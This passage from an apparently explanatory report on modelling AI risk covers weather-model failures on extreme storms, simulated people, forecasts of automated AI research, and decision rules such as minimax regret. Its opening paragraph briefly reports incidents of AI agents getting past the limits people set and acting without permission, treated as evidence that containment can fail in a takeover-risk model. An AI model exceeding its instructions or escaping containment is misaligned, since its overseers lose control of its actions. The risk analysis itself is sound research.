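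The incidents are more useful as evidence about individual steps. They show that agents can get past the limits people set for them, so modelers no longer have to rely on stories alone to estimate this. In Barrett and Baum's tree, they are evidence about whether containment fails, although entering one outside system is far short of dominating the world. They also show a gap in the ransomware model, which starts with the number of criminal gangs. An agent can act without permission even when no criminal is involved, so a model of such cases would have to start with the number of agents at work and how often they exceed their instructions.

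### Rankings and totals

The best argument for models that use expert estimates is that people can dispute specific numbers, which they can't do with a vague claim that AI makes cybercrime "much worse". Anyone who thinks there are 40 ransomware gangs instead of ten can change that number and see the estimated loss rise to about $410 million.

Such models can also rank safeguards correctly even when their estimates of total loss are badly wrong. Suppose better backups would cut the chance that encryption does serious harm from 80% to 40%, while faster software updates would cut the chance of a break-in from 60% to 45%. Backups would reduce the yearly loss by half and updates by a quarter. With 40 gangs, both savings would be four times as large, and backups would still save more.

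This works only if the attackers don't adapt. Murray and colleagues mention that the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. Backups would do little to prevent the theft.

Deciding how much to spend is harder, because that depends on the total losses. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the losses would save about $4 million at the bottom of the simulated experts' range for the AI of October 2025, and nearly $900 million at the top. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but a regulator who compares a model's output with a fixed limit on risk has to use some number. With a range this wide, the same AI system could pass or fail depending on which end the regulator chose.

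## Whether AI-generated data can fill the gaps

AI could perhaps generate substitutes for missing real data. A program that has learned how storms behave can simulate thousands of years of hurricanes, and a language model can play the researchers, voters and ministers whose behaviour nobody has measured. Weather forecasting is the best field for testing this idea, because weather services already use machine-learning models and can check their forecasts every day.

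### Learning the weather from its record

A learned weather model is a world model in the machine-learning sense. Its builders show a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, let it predict the state a few hours later, and adjust its parameters to make the error smaller. For a six-hour step this can be written as

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere, M is the network and θ stands for its parameters. To forecast ten days ahead, the computer applies M 40 times, using each output as the next input.

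The training examples come from reanalysis, the partly simulated record of past weather that climate modellers also use. FourCastNet, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, was trained on snapshots taken every six hours from 1979 to 2015, about 54,000 in total. A trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, so it can produce enormous numbers of forecasts with little computing power. But most of the training snapshots show ordinary weather, and very few show the most violent storms.

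### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet from scratch without the snapshots that contained tropical storms of roughly Category 3 or above, about a quarter of the total, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics, while Category 5 storms in the reanalysis have pressures below 970 hPa.

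They also trained versions with other gaps, five copies of each, for 25 models in all:

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of snapshots, with all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin, tested in that basin | Many storms well below 970 hPa |

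The second row rules out a mere shortage of data as the explanation. In the third row, the model often predicted that storms already stronger than any in its training data would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first. These forecasts would have led people to prepare for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

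The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The versions in the first three rows were about equally accurate on global weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms.

The last row is more encouraging, because it shows that a model trained without any strong storms from the Western Pacific could learn about them from storms in the Atlantic and elsewhere. On 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, it did about as well as the fully trained version. The training data also still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 hurricane, but these didn't help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical storms get theirs from condensing water vapour.

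Even the fully trained model had not learned the physics completely. Near the centre of its storms, the winds and pressures did not balance as they do in real ones. It apparently forecast strong storms well because its training data included similar ones, so a physical rule that happened to hold in that data would be a doubtful basis for forecasting storms unlike those in it. Sun and colleagues studied only one model, which they chose partly because it took little compute to train, but they expect newer models to have the same limitation.

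### Records, misses and false alarms

Other researchers have tested newer models on real extremes without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the temperature or wind passed the most extreme value for that month between 1979 and 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm.

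Over the whole year, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, the leading European physics-based model. But HRES predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record. With a hard ceiling of 38°C, for example, a model would be off by one degree on a 39°C day and by four degrees on a 42°C day.

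However, a test that looks only at days when a record fell rewards a forecaster who predicts records all the time. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran further tests that counted false alarms, which HRES also won. Zhang then worked with a second team on the same problem. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models in 2022. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, their percentages imply these counts:

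| Model | Correct forecasts | False alarms | Missed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 182 | 816 |

The best model in this table depends on how harmful a missed record is compared with a false alarm. Aurora is best if they are equally harmful, but HRES is best if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful. Most people planning for a deadly heatwave would probably judge that it is.

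The AI models forecast few records partly because of how their builders trained them. A network that minimizes the average squared error learns to predict the mean. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, the mean is 37.2°C, so the network would not forecast that a 40°C record will be broken, even though it had learned the odds correctly. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted one.

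Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing an ensemble of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such models with the European physics-based ensemble at forecasting heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, but only 9 to 17% were hotter than every run from Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16%, although the AI models still scored better on broader measures.

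The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which weather dataset is used as the reference. Two standard datasets gave 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for the year, and only 317,268 were in both. At weather stations, WeatherNext 2 and the other AI model missed 50 to 52% of records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63%, so the AI models still led, but by less.

These results weaken the claim that AI models are worse at forecasting extremes. They don't contradict the experiment with the missing storms, because a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid. A model can forecast it using examples from elsewhere, much as FourCastNet used Atlantic storms to forecast Pacific ones. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and say that their results do not rule out poor forecasts of conditions beyond the training data.

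### Catalogues of storms that never happened

Insurers want artificial storms for their catalogues and need to know how often each would occur. Gao proposes starting a learned weather model from a real day and feeding its output back into it for decades, so that storms appear on their own. Each run covers the whole globe, so it would show when bad seasons in different regions coincide. Gao tested the first step with a 50-year run and reports that it used about a tenth of the usual computation.

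But Gao expects the peaks of these storms to be too weak, and would correct them using formulas for rare extremes, past observations and insurers' records. The catalogue's most important numbers, the strengths of the worst storms, would therefore come from this correction, and so from the same short history as before.

Extra simulated years can hide this problem. Suppose an extreme storm comes once in 200 years. A 40-year training record has only an 18% chance of containing one. If the trained model produces such storms half as often as they really occur, a run of 10,000 years will contain about 25 of them, give or take 5. The insurer gets a precise but wrong estimate of one storm in 400 years, and running the model for a million years would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Sun and colleagues also warn that the length of the training record will still limit the accuracy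 of statistics from long AI-generated runs.

The insurer AXA has used NVIDIA's Earth-2 platform to generate alternative versions of the hurricanes Helene and Milton, according to Gao. This is a more modest use, because both storms actually happened. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), researchers at AXA and the French institute INRIA, tested how well AI models forecast cyclones. They found that WeatherNext 2's model predicted a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it underestimated the peak winds, which largely determine the damage, while the physics-based ensemble was within 10% on average.

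Part of the error seems to come from the training data. The reanalysis underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' winds stayed close to those in the reanalysis even after further training on better data. Beucler and colleagues point out that AI models depend on physics-based models for their training data, and usually for their starting conditions and the records used to score them. If the physics-based models got worse, the AI models would too.

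A learned model can also help people search for disasters. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a learned weather model to find small changes in the starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes. An emergency planner can use such a storm to test an evacuation plan, but not to estimate how often such storms occur, because Hakim and Agrawal deliberately searched for it.

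Sun and colleagues suggest combining AI and physics-based models. An AI model that needs little compute would pick out simulations heading towards an extreme storm, and a physics-based model would then simulate those in full. The results could go into the next AI model's training data. This could provide examples of storms that nobody has observed, because the laws of motion and heat used in the physics-based model still apply to them.

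### Simulated people and war games

A language model learns from text much as FourCastNet learns from weather data. It can take a description of a person, company or government and produce a plausible account of what they would do next. This appeals to modellers because human behaviour is the weakest part of many simulations. An epidemiologist might ask 1,000 simulated citizens how many deaths it would take for them to stay at home.

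To check the simulated answers, researchers have to put the same questions to real people. They should also ask the real people twice, because people's inconsistency limits how closely a simulation can match them. If people repeat 80% of their own answers two weeks later, and the simulated versions match 60%, the simulation reproduces people's answers three-quarters as well as the people themselves do. But a good match on familiar survey questions is weak evidence that the simulation can predict behaviour in a situation that the people have never faced and the training text doesn't describe.

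In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts predicted a much smaller increase in losses from AI than the human experts did. The simulated experts were therefore a poor substitute for the human ones, though this difference doesn't show which group was right.

Simulated people also share their mistakes, because one model plays them all. The formula for counting independent models applies here too. If the errors of any two simulated citizens have a correlation of only 0.1, then 1,000 of them are worth

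1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent people. Adding another million would not help.

Simulated governments are even harder to check. Researchers can have language models play rival states in a crisis thousands of times and count how often war breaks out. They can also test whether rewording the instructions changes the count, and if it does, the count depends on more than the crisis itself. But there are too few real nuclear crises to compare the count with, and much of what people have written about nuclear war is fiction or strategy, which a language model may imitate.

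People can play the governments instead. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, and in the tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, players take the parts of political leaders and AI companies. They bring their own knowledge and rivalries, and can try things the designers never thought of. A player might discover that a treaty is useless because nobody can inspect the other side's data centres, or that two governments understood the same promise differently.

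The results aren't real-world frequencies, though. If 12 of 40 games end with an agreement to slow down, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 18 to 45%, but that rate applies only to games with these rules and these kinds of players. If the designers made inspections easier in the game, more games might end in agreement without the real world being any safer.

### Generated runs of AI progress

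The same circularity affects AI-generated data on AI progress. Suppose a modeller uses Kwa's equations to generate 10,000 imaginary years of research at AI companies, setting α, the exponent for research labour, to 0.2. Anyone who then estimates α from these data will get almost exactly 0.2. The imaginary years can show what an α of 0.2 would lead to, and a fast learned copy of the model could help explore millions of parameter combinations, but neither provides evidence about α at a real company.

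Asking a language model to imagine a laboratory where AI does 99% of the research doesn't solve the shortage of data. The model might draw on what people have written about research and combine those facts in a way that no one had considered. But no text records how productive such a laboratory is, and there are no tested laws for estimating its productivity, as there are for simulating storms that no one has observed.

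AI systems could still help to collect real data. If a company gives AI agents actual research problems, varies how many agents and chips each team gets, and measures the results, those results are observations, even though no person did the work. Modellers could learn something from them about how far extra labour makes up for a shortage of chips, at least for small projects.

FourCastNet's success across ocean basins is the best reason to expect more than this. Its training data included no strong Pacific storms, yet it learned something about them from strong storms elsewhere. Perhaps modellers could similarly learn about highly automated AI research from the parts of AI research that are already almost fully automated, such as making a piece of code run faster, or from other industries that have been automated.

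For that to work, the precedent would have to resemble AI research in the ways that matter. Meteorologists can explain why an Atlantic hurricane is a good guide to a Pacific typhoon but not to a North Sea storm, which can have similar wind speeds but forms differently. Nobody can yet say whether automating code optimization resembles automating the choice of experiments, or whether the two could produce similar numbers for different reasons.

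Researchers could test this by copying Sun and colleagues' experimental design. They would hold out the most automated teams' data, fit a model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the held-out results. Then they would add the precedent from another field and see whether the predictions improve. They would have to score the model on the held-out teams alone, because FourCastNet's overall accuracy hardly changed when it lost the ability to forecast the strongest storms. The test would need measurements from several teams with very different levels of automation, and AI companies have published almost none.

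## Using a simulation when data are thin

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare for advanced AI before anyone has measured how productive an automated laboratory would be. Even a weakly tested model can help them find which unknowns affect a decision most. It can sometimes also show that the same choice is best across all plausible values of those unknowns.

### Sorting and varying the inputs

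A careful user first separates measured inputs from guessed ones. In Kwa's model, for example, present compute is close to a measurement, while *v*, which sets how quickly further progress automates the remaining research, is a guess. Sarma and colleagues similarly grade the evidence behind AI forecasts, based on how consistent and independent the signals are rather than how well they have predicted anything. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust, scaling laws as medium, and predictions of specific dates as low.

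The next step is to vary each guessed input while holding the others fixed. The earlier examples did this for three inputs of Kwa's model, around a central estimate of 5.1 years for AI to go from half of AI research in January 2026 to 99% of it. Here are those results, with all three inputs also changed at once:

| Input varied | Range | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.7 to 7.5 |
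| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 10-fold to 3-fold | 4.0 to 6.4 |
| Uplift at the start | 4 to 1.4 | 3.9 to 6.1 |
| All three together | Fastest to slowest | 1.6 to 11.3 |

The range in the last row is much wider than the others, so someone who varies only one input at a time will underestimate the uncertainty. The three guesses are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but nobody knows the inputs well enough to say how unlikely that is.

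Even the last row assumes that Kwa's equations are right. To allow for structural uncertainty, the user has to run models with different equations. Climate scientists often average the results of such models, but *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) points out that there is no generally accepted way to weight them. Equal weights have no compelling justification, and nobody has shown that a model that matches past data on some variable will predict the future climate well. Models of AI progress have hardly any past data to match, so it seems better to report each result separately.

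A result should also come with its conditions. An accurate summary of the table would be that if compute grows 2.6-fold a year and Kwa's equations hold, AI will do 99% of AI research sometime between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2037. Reporting only "2032" leaves out both the range and the assumptions.

### When a measurement is worth its price

More data would narrow the range, but data cost money. The *value of information* is the amount by which a measurement is expected to improve a decision. If no result could change the decision, the value is zero.

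Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system will enable criminals to do $100 million of damage to power companies. Extra defences would cost $30 million and prevent all of that damage. The expected damage without them is $20 million, so the officials should not buy the defences. They should buy them only if the chance of the damage is above 30%.

A perfect test would tell the officials whether the system is dangerous. They would then spend $30 million in 20% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $6 million. The test lowers the expected cost from $20 million to $6 million, so it is worth up to $14 million. Less reliable tests are worth less:

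| Test | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $14 million |
| Flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones | 67% | 5% | $8.8 million |
| Flags 50% of dangerous systems and 40% of harmless ones | 24% | 17% | Nothing |

The last test provides some evidence, but the chance of danger stays below 30% even after a warning, so the officials would ignore the warning.

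Higher stakes can make a test less valuable. If the possible damage were $1 billion, the defences would be worth buying whenever the chance of danger was above 3%. The officials would buy them without any test, and would still buy them after an all-clear from the second test, which leaves a 5% chance of danger. The second test would therefore be worth nothing, although a perfect test would be worth $24 million.

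All of this depends on the 20% figure. If the officials could defend 5% as easily as 50%, they could not use the calculation to decide what to do.

### Choosing without probabilities

*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can assign credible probabilities to the scenarios. An option's *regret* in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

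Suppose a government can impose costly AI safeguards now or wait. The first two rows of this invented example give the total cost in billions of dollars, including damage from AI:

| | AI progress stalls | Progress stays steady | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now | 30 | 30 | 50 | |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 40 | 100 | |
| Regret of acting now | 30 | 0 | 0 | **30** |
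| Regret of waiting | 0 | 10 | 50 | **50** |

The government should act now, because it could lose at most $30 billion by acting unnecessarily and $50 billion by waiting too long.

Minimax regret isn't simply pessimistic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951, objecting to an earlier rule by Abraham Wald that compares only the worst outcomes. If the safeguards barely worked, so that acting now cost $90 billion when progress accelerates, Wald's rule would still favour acting, because waiting could cost $100 billion. But the largest regret of waiting would fall to $10 billion, so minimax regret would favour waiting.

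Minimax regret also has weaknesses. It treats a far-fetched scenario the same as a likely one, so whoever writes the list of scenarios has a lot of influence. An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the government could also subsidize AI companies, which would gain it $40 billion if progress stalls but cost it $100 billion if progress stays steady and $200 billion if it accelerates. The subsidy has by far the largest regret, but it is the best option if progress stalls, so adding it raises the regret in that scenario to $70 billion for acting now and $40 billion for waiting. The largest regret across all scenarios is then $70 billion for acting now and $50 billion for waiting, so the rule now favours waiting.

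### Six climate models and seven discount rates

The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors have applied minimax regret to climate policy, where models give different results and nobody can say which is right. In their first study, they took six policies, each the best under one of six climate models, and calculated how much each policy would cost if a different model were correct.

DeCanio and colleagues added uncertainty about the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. At 1% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today. At 7%, it counts as about $900. Disagreement over the rate is partly about future economic growth and partly about how much people today owe to later generations, an ethical question that more climate data can't settle.

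Six climate models and seven discount rates give 42 combinations. The team compared 43 policies, one designed for each combination plus a policy of doing nothing. The policy chosen by minimax regret used a low discount rate of 2% and kept warming below 2°C under most assumptions about costs and damages. Low rates favour early cuts in emissions, so a planner who can't decide which discount rate is right still gets a fairly definite answer.

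*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule to 100 combinations of published climate and economic components. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but keeps the different structures separate. This approach also favours faster emissions cuts.

Both studies assume that one of the listed models is correct, though all of them could be wrong. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each scenario a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously to take it as a possibility. These weights aren't probabilities and need not add up to 1, so raising one doesn't require lowering the others. In the safeguards example, if accelerating progress had a weight of 0.5 and the other scenarios had a weight of 1, the regret of 50 from waiting would count as 25. The largest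 regret from waiting would then be smaller than the largest regret from acting, so the government would wait. It would act only if the weight on accelerating progress were above 0.6.

They also allow for a possibility that nobody has listed by setting limits on how good or bad its outcome could be. This makes the assumptions more realistic, but somebody still has to choose the weights and limits by judgement.

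### Could a superintelligence supply the missing data?

In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski ask whether a very capable AI could solve the problem of missing data, rather than using minimax regret to choose an AI policy. They illustrate the problem with a May 2024 election poll. About 54% of the people who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted answered. If nothing is known about the others, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

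Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker assumptions, such as a limit on how much the two groups differ, which give a range. They found that published machine-learning research mostly replaces missing data with invented values, based on assumptions like the pollsters'. They therefore doubt that AI of the current type will be better than people at finding credible assumptions, though they don't rule out that a future system could be.

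The paper is more convincing about the data than about the limits of AI. A future AI might well think of better assumptions than an economist would, or find a cheap way to reach the people who didn't answer. But it could not work out their votes just by analysing the existing answers better. Studies of AI uplift have the same problem, because programmers who refuse to work without AI are missing from the results.

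### Scenarios, choices and triggers

DeCanio and colleagues also assume that the planner chooses a policy and never revises it. Real governments can change course, and Sarma and colleagues base their advice on this. They want officials to treat AI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

They also recommend linking forecasts to choices. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a minister decide what to do. It would be more useful to know how that chance changes if the government funds more testing or signs an agreement with a rival.

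Different policies also need different evidence. Safety measures should respond to what an AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market, but governments need years to set up the programmes, so they have to start that work before the job losses begin. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

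Finally, governments should decide in advance which events will make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second shows how hard triggers are to define. Under Kwa's equations, the uplift figures from surveys in 2026 imply that AI did between 29% and 75% of the research, so officials could have argued either that AI had passed the threshold or that it was far below it.

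Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. But a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could at least commit to publishing its reasons if it decides to do nothing.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal found serious errors in the model behind *AI 2027* and objected to people basing major life decisions on such forecasts. On this view, a detailed bad model is worse than admitting ignorance, because the equations and exact dates make guesses look like research. titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warns against steps that would do great harm if the forecast were wrong.

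Others reply that doing nothing is also a bet on a model of the future. Someone who stays in an ordinary job is usually assuming, without stating it, that the next decade will resemble the last, and nobody can check an unstated assumption for errors. These critics also doubt that one plan can always suit every forecast. A person who expects human-level AI in three years might join a government immediately, while one who expects it in thirty might first spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise could work badly in both cases.

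Every plan rests on assumptions, but this doesn't make a detailed model better than a rough one. *AI 2027*'s simulation gave a date in the 2030s even when a critic started it with an absurdly short time horizon, so its precise dates added little to a plain statement that superhuman coding might be possible within ten years. Planning only for 2027 is an example of what Dominitz and Manski call *incredible certitude*, strong belief without a credible basis. Someone who dismisses the whole subject because the model had bugs makes the opposite mistake and is what they call a *nihilist*, a person who ignores credible information.

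A practical test is to replace the model with a rival model and see whether the decision changes. A government that funds a testing team would probably do so whether the forecast was 2028 or 2040. A student who leaves university because of a forecast of 2027 is relying on that date. But the student can often go back later, and a decision that is easy to reverse needs less evidence.

Acting too early causes harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over small ones, and research that nobody starts because of regulation. The harm from acting too late is easier to see, but it isn't necessarily greater.

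### The most useful measurements

Among the inputs varied earlier, *v* had the largest effect. Repeated uplift studies could help to estimate it. In Kwa's model, the ratio of automated to unautomated work, *r*, is uplift minus one. If *r* rises from r₁ to r₂ in one year and keeps growing at the same rate, the time left until AI does 99% of the research is

T = ln(99 / r₂) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

years. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2, T is 6.6 years. If it goes from 1.5 to 2.5, T is 3.8 years. A second study a year after the first could therefore tell a forecaster much more than a single study, provided both measured uplift accurately and in the same way.

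Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomized trial of the benefit from *extra* capability. A company could give some researchers its newest model and others the previous one. This would also make recruitment easier, since nobody would have to work without AI. The obstacle is size. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × s² / d²

where *d* is the difference to detect and *s* is the spread in task times, both measured in natural logarithms. If *s* is 1, a trial needs about 33 tasks per group to detect a doubling of speed, but about 800 to detect the 15% gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated as the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

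Their wish list for AI companies includes several other items:

| Information | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024 | Rivals could learn from it |
| Spending on staff, experiments and automated researchers | Comparing years requires a special price index, because chips get cheaper and wages don't |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Cheap to collect, but reveals hiring plans |
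| Results of AI working alone on real training problems | Could expose unreleased methods |
| Progress of teams given random amounts of labour and compute | Expensive, and disrupts normal work |

For the last item, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to lower the cost. An even cheaper substitute, though it would yield only opinions, is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. In Kwa's model, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.7, the answers would be 1.15, 1.62 and 1.87 times as much, and the third is the product of the first two. If the managers' third answer were well above the product of their first two, it would suggest that labour and compute are harder to substitute than Kwa assumes.

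Longer tasks would make the time horizon measurable again. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks of 160 hours each, with three successful human attempts at each, and half of all attempts failed. The attempts would take 28,800 hours of work and cost $2.9 million at $100 an hour. That is little compared with what AI companies spend, but the tasks would soon be out of date. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 16 to 160 hours in about 13 months, and METR would need much of that time to collect the human results.

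### What companies had to disclose by late 2026

Laws require some disclosure, but little of the data that modelers want. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models record their training compute and give the figure to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law makes companies publish how much AI speeds up their research.

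Many leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks under voluntary commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Sarma and colleagues report that these frameworks already commit many of the companies to test for severe risks, including automated AI research. But the companies have no common standard for reporting the results, and each worries about losing out if it shares more than its rivals.

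Outside evaluators have obtained more detailed information, but only with the companies' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some models before their release. METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but the public report omits most of the best evidence.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start recording the automation of their research in a standard format now, even if they keep the figures private at first. Regulators or trusted evaluators could later receive the totals without the technical details. Once a year, an evaluator could publish a company's uplift, the only figure needed to calculate T, without revealing how the company trains its models.
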